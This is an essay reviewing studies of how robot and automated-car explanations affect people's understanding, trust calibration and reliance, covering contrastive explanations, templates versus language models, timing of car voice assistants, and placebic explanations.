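Suppose the kitchen robot tells its owner that it is going to the dishwasher first because the door is closed. A researcher could ask the owner to rate the explanation or how well they now understand the robot. The researcher could also describe a new situation, such as a closed cupboard and a stack of clean plates, and ask what the robot will do. The owner's answer can be wrong, so it tests their understanding rather than their feeling of understanding. Other options are to let the robot make mistakes and count how often the owner relies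 on it when it is right and when it is wrong, or to time how long the owner and robot take to clear the table together.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but people can read too much into them. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three designs for explaining how an assistive robot avoids objects. People favoured the second design, which balanced detail and clarity. They rated it more complete and more detailed than the first, and rated the robot as more dependable. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in completeness remained statistically significant. None of these ratings shows whether people could predict where the robot would go next.

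Some researchers ask people to predict what a robot will do. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot and asked them to predict whether it would succeed in picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere. They were studying failures such as slips and freezing, but the same question would work after an explanation. The driverless-car system CW-Net passed a test of this kind.

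*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) came closer to measuring joint work. People watched simulated robots fail and tried to identify the solution. Those who saw explanations written by the researchers improved significantly more than those who saw none (p = 0.038). For explanations generated by a model, the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.060). The paper concludes that both kinds of explanation work equally well, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to establish that.

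Too few studies test whether explanations help the people who receive them. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reviewed studies of robots that reason about people's beliefs and found none that used criteria designed for evaluating explanations.

### How more trust can lead to worse decisions

Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a robot and how reliable it is. A higher trust rating can therefore be a bad sign when people already rely on the robot more than its reliability justifies.

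Suppose a robot sorts 100 kitchen items by whether they can go in the dishwasher, and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. For each item, the owner either accepts the robot's decision or overrules it, and overruling a wrong decision corrects it.

| | No explanation | Plausible explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner accepts when the robot is right (out of 70) | 56 | 66 | 66 |
| Owner accepts when the robot is wrong (out of 30) | 6 | 24 | 3 |
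| Total accepted | 62 | 90 | 69 |
| Items in the right place | 80 | 72 | 93 |

The robot gives the plausible explanation, such as "This bowl is ceramic, so it's safe", whether or not it has identified the material correctly. With this explanation, the owner accepts 90 decisions instead of 62 and would probably report more trust. But eight more items end up in the wrong place, and the owner does barely better than someone who accepts every decision.

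The informative explanation is "I read the symbol on the base as dishwasher-safe." The owner can turn the bowl over and see that the robot misread the symbol. Total acceptance rises only slightly, but 93 items end up in the right place.

People also need to know which of the robot's decisions to accept, not just how many. An owner who accepted 70 decisions at random would rely on the robot exactly as often as it was right, but on average only 58 items would end up in the right place.

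*Trust Me on This* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a study without a robot. It tested how explanations affected people's trust in answers from a language model that searches documents, and their trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Contrastive explanations should help people by leaving out reasons irrelevant to the foil. In Winikoff's tests on random trees, the typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons. Contrastive explanations therefore leave out more as the agent's program becomes more complex.

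To test whether explanations help people, he recruited participants online and assigned each to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone supporting a search-and-rescue team. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations side by side.

| What the system did | Contrastive reason | What the full explanation added | Preferred version |
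|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | They were all at home | It had not collected them and wanted to make pancakes | Contrastive |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | It wanted to make the mix and the pancakes | Contrastive |
| Flipped a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | The first side was ready, and it wanted to cook pancakes | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not there yet | Its battery was low, and it had no new requests | Full |
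| Gave supplies to a responder | It was with the responder, and had the supplies but had not delivered them | Its wider goals, its battery level and the lack of new requests | Neither |
| Flew towards the supply depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | Its wider goals, its battery level and the lack of new requests | Neither |

Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, about 35 in each group, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings.

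The two scenarios in which people preferred the full version show how much the foil matters. In the spatula scenario, the foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. Winikoff suspects that participants weren't thinking of that option, so the short answer left out what they wanted to hear, that the first side was ready.

The drone's short answer has a similar problem. Its foil was charging the battery, so the answer left out the low battery. But the drone had just accepted a request to guide a responder, so a reader would more naturally ask why it wasn't doing that, and the low battery is the reason. When a robot guesses the wrong foil, its explanation can be short and true without answering the person's question.

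### Did any explanation beat none?

It did not. Neither full nor contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation, and neither made people more confident that the system had done the right thing. The median trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.50 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Full | 3.00 | 3.17 |

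Contrastive explanations did significantly better than full ones for both systems. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the two medians for full explanations the other way round, but they are the lowest in either order.)

In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. These were also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation in a direct comparison, so a designer who asked only about preference would have chosen the version that reduced confidence.

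Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. He also cites 2019 work by Kaptein and colleagues, in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations repeated things people already knew. The wording may also have lowered trust in the last two scenarios. The drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but its full explanation mentioned a task of guiding the responder, which gave attentive readers good reason to trust it less. This mismatch can't account for the results in the spatula and charging scenarios.

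We can't tell from the experiment whether explanations improve understanding, because Winikoff asked about understanding only when people had received an explanation. Contrastive explanations scored higher than full ones on understanding in one scenario out of six, with a p-value of 0.041, which is weak evidence given that there were six tests. The systems also behaved sensibly every time, so more trust was appropriate, but nobody had a chance to use an explanation to catch a mistake.

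None of the six actions was very surprising either. Few people would wonder why a robot making pancakes takes ingredients from a cupboard, and Wang and colleagues found that the demand for explanations depends heavily on surprise. The result is a good reason not to explain everything, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a robot does something baffling.

The benefit may also depend on what people use the explanation for. Winikoff describes a 2021 study by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations of a driverless car's behaviour did not improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but people who received the contrastive ones were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

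### Templates and language models

Once a robot has found the right reason, it still has to put that reason into words. It can use a template, which is a fixed sentence with gaps for the details, such as "I could not [action] because [step] failed." A language model can write something more natural, so people might prefer it.

*Templated vs. Generative* (LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues, 2024) compared templates with a language model for explaining robot failures. According to Love and colleagues, people found the language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than the templated ones.

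Templates may have done better because they put the failed step in the same place every time, so a listener soon learns where to find it. A language model's output can vary a lot, even when the model is rewriting facts from a database. The model that Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues used to shorten explanations usually did so very well, but one of its rewrites was still 941 words long.

Language models have improved considerably since 2024, so a current one might win the same comparison. Ratings of understandability and trust also don't show which explanations would help someone fix the robot. For now, the result is a reason to test a language model against a simple template before assuming fluent text is better.

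It matters when a robot explains a failure, as well as how. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared a system that explained failures after they happened with one that predicted problems and explained them beforehand. People trusted the predictive system more, thought it more intelligent, and rated its explanations as more understandable and timely. A warning also gives people time to help, for example by moving a chair before the robot gets stuck behind it.

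### When should a car explain itself?

Timing is especially important in cars, where an explanation can arrive too late to be useful or distract someone at a bad moment. Research on this often builds on *Why did my car just do that?*, a 2015 driving-simulator study by Koo and colleagues. The simulated car braked automatically and gave a "how" message (such as "The car is braking"), a "why" message (such as "Obstacle ahead"), both, or neither.

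The "how" message led to poor driving. Drivers preferred the "why" message and drove better with it. They drove most safely with both messages, so here too the explanation people liked best wasn't the one that helped them most. But receiving both also caused more negative feelings, perhaps because drivers had more to take in.

Those participants still had to drive. A passenger in a fully driverless car may be watching the road or a film, and *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested whether the car's voice assistant should take this into account. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 each sat in the passenger seat of a virtual-reality car and experienced six kinds of event with each of two versions of the assistant.

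One version spoke at every event, such as a pedestrian crossing or a delayed arrival. The selective version spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance, so the software didn't have to work out whether the passenger was busy.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Spoke at every event | Spoke selectively |
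|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or stay silent | 4.95 | 4.96 |

All the differences except the one in trust were statistically significant. People found the selective version less useful when it stayed silent, with the rating for the pedestrian crossing, for example, falling from 4.71 to 2.39. When it only delayed a message, usefulness didn't change significantly and people found the communication more appropriate. Waiting seems better than interrupting or saying nothing when the information will still matter in 20 seconds.

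Although average trust was nearly identical, people who already trusted automated cars tended to trust the selective version more, while sceptical people tended to trust it less (the correlation was 0.72). One passenger wanted to hear about an emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too." Someone who already assumes the car has noticed gains little from that message.

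Silence did not clearly reduce mental effort, either. During the two events that passengers watched on the road, their pupils widened more when the car said nothing. Pupils can widen with effort, so these passengers may have been watching more closely to check that the car was responding.

Both versions gave the same message about the emergency vehicle at the same moment, but people rated it as more of an interruption when it came from the selective version (2.46 against 1.90). Perhaps a message stands out more in a quieter car. Whatever the reason, ratings of an identical message differed by about half a point, so small differences in these ratings should be interpreted with caution.

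The selective version could stay silent about the pedestrian partly because the passenger could see the road. A blind passenger can't, so the same silence could leave them wondering why the car has stopped. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) reports that blind and low-vision people were used to trusting others with their safety when they travelled, but that this trust was limited and depended on timely explanations and consistent behaviour.

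Explanations also have to be accurate. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis, describes a simulated driving study with 232 people in which some of the car's explanations contained errors. The errors lowered people's ratings of the car's driving, even though the driving was identical. This can be sensible, because a car that misdescribes the road may also have misperceived it. But it also shows that people judge driving partly by the explanation, so a convincing explanation might make poor driving look better.

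### Explanations with no content

Some explanations may raise trust simply because they sound like explanations. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested this with 30 people and an app that recommended meals. One group received real explanations, one received none, and one received "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information, such as saying that the app recommended a meal because its algorithm had selected it. People given placebic explanations trusted the app about as much as people given real ones. Each group had only about ten people, so the finding is tentative.

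*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next, with 213 people, again without a robot. Pictures, rules and sentences all raised trust compared with no explanation, and the format made no significant difference. But people's ratings of how well they could understand and predict the system did not show the same improvement, even though the explanations contained information and so weren't placebos.

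Robot studies suggest that people can at least tell a more informative explanation from a less informative one. *REX* (2024) describes an online study of a robot that changes its plan when a conflict arises. People reported significantly more trust and satisfaction when the robot explained the reasoning behind the conflict and its solution than when it named only the type of conflict. In the surveys by Kopecka and Wang, people also gave low scores to explanations that only restated the robot's action.

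That is only partly reassuring. The thin explanations in *REX* still named a type of conflict, so the study didn't test an empty one. People can also spot a missing reason much more easily than a false one. If the kitchen robot says it skipped a cup "because I skipped it", the owner will notice, but if it says the dishwasher was full, the owner has to open the door to check. However, Winikoff's results show that adding a "because" doesn't always raise trust.

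### More confident, but hardly more accurate

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) shows how much confidence can differ from accuracy. It studied a language model rather than a robot or other embodied agent, but it used the prediction test that robot studies often lack. Twenty-eight people saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

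Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the questions a second time may also have increased their confidence.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict a model's answers. Their examples suggest that an explanation helps when it states a rule that also applies to the new question. But a persuasive detail could mislead people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how the model would answer a question about police officers.

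A robot's owner could make the same mistake. If the robot says it won't put a bowl in the dishwasher because the bowl is wooden, the owner may conclude that it will keep wooden spoons out too. That prediction will be wrong if the robot's software recognises wooden bowls but not wooden spoons. The explanation would have made the owner more confident and less likely to check.

### Short sessions and long use

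Almost all of this evidence comes from brief encounters. Winikoff's participants read short descriptions, and Hamid and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour. Many other studies use videos, which are cheaper and safer than bringing people into a room with a robot.

Video studies may be good enough for some questions. *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024) tested four ways of explaining four types of failure with 24 people who were in the room with the robot, and the results were consistent with an earlier online study. But the study was about how people perceived the explanations. Videos are a poor test of whether people would trust a robot to carry a hot pan past a child, because viewers risk nothing by trusting it.

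*When to explain* (Love, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), a field study of how robots should explain failures to older adults, found that preferences were unstable and depended on the context, including the organisation in which people used the robot. A single rating may therefore be a poor guide to what the same person will want later.

Short sessions are particularly poor tests of whether people learn when to rely on a robot. If a robot makes a mistake in one of every 50 tasks on average, almost four in five participants who watch it do 12 tasks would see no mistakes, so they couldn't learn whether its explanations reveal them. Researchers can add errors deliberately, but people may then become more suspicious than they would be at home.

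There are few long-term studies, and their results may differ from those of single sessions. Winikoff cites work by Kaptein and colleagues on a long-term health-support application for children with type 1 diabetes, in which explanations made people less likely to follow the recommendations. Someone who lives with a robot might learn which of its explanations to check, or might stop listening to them. An owner who has heard about the closed dishwasher door every evening for a month could easily miss it when the robot gives a different reason.
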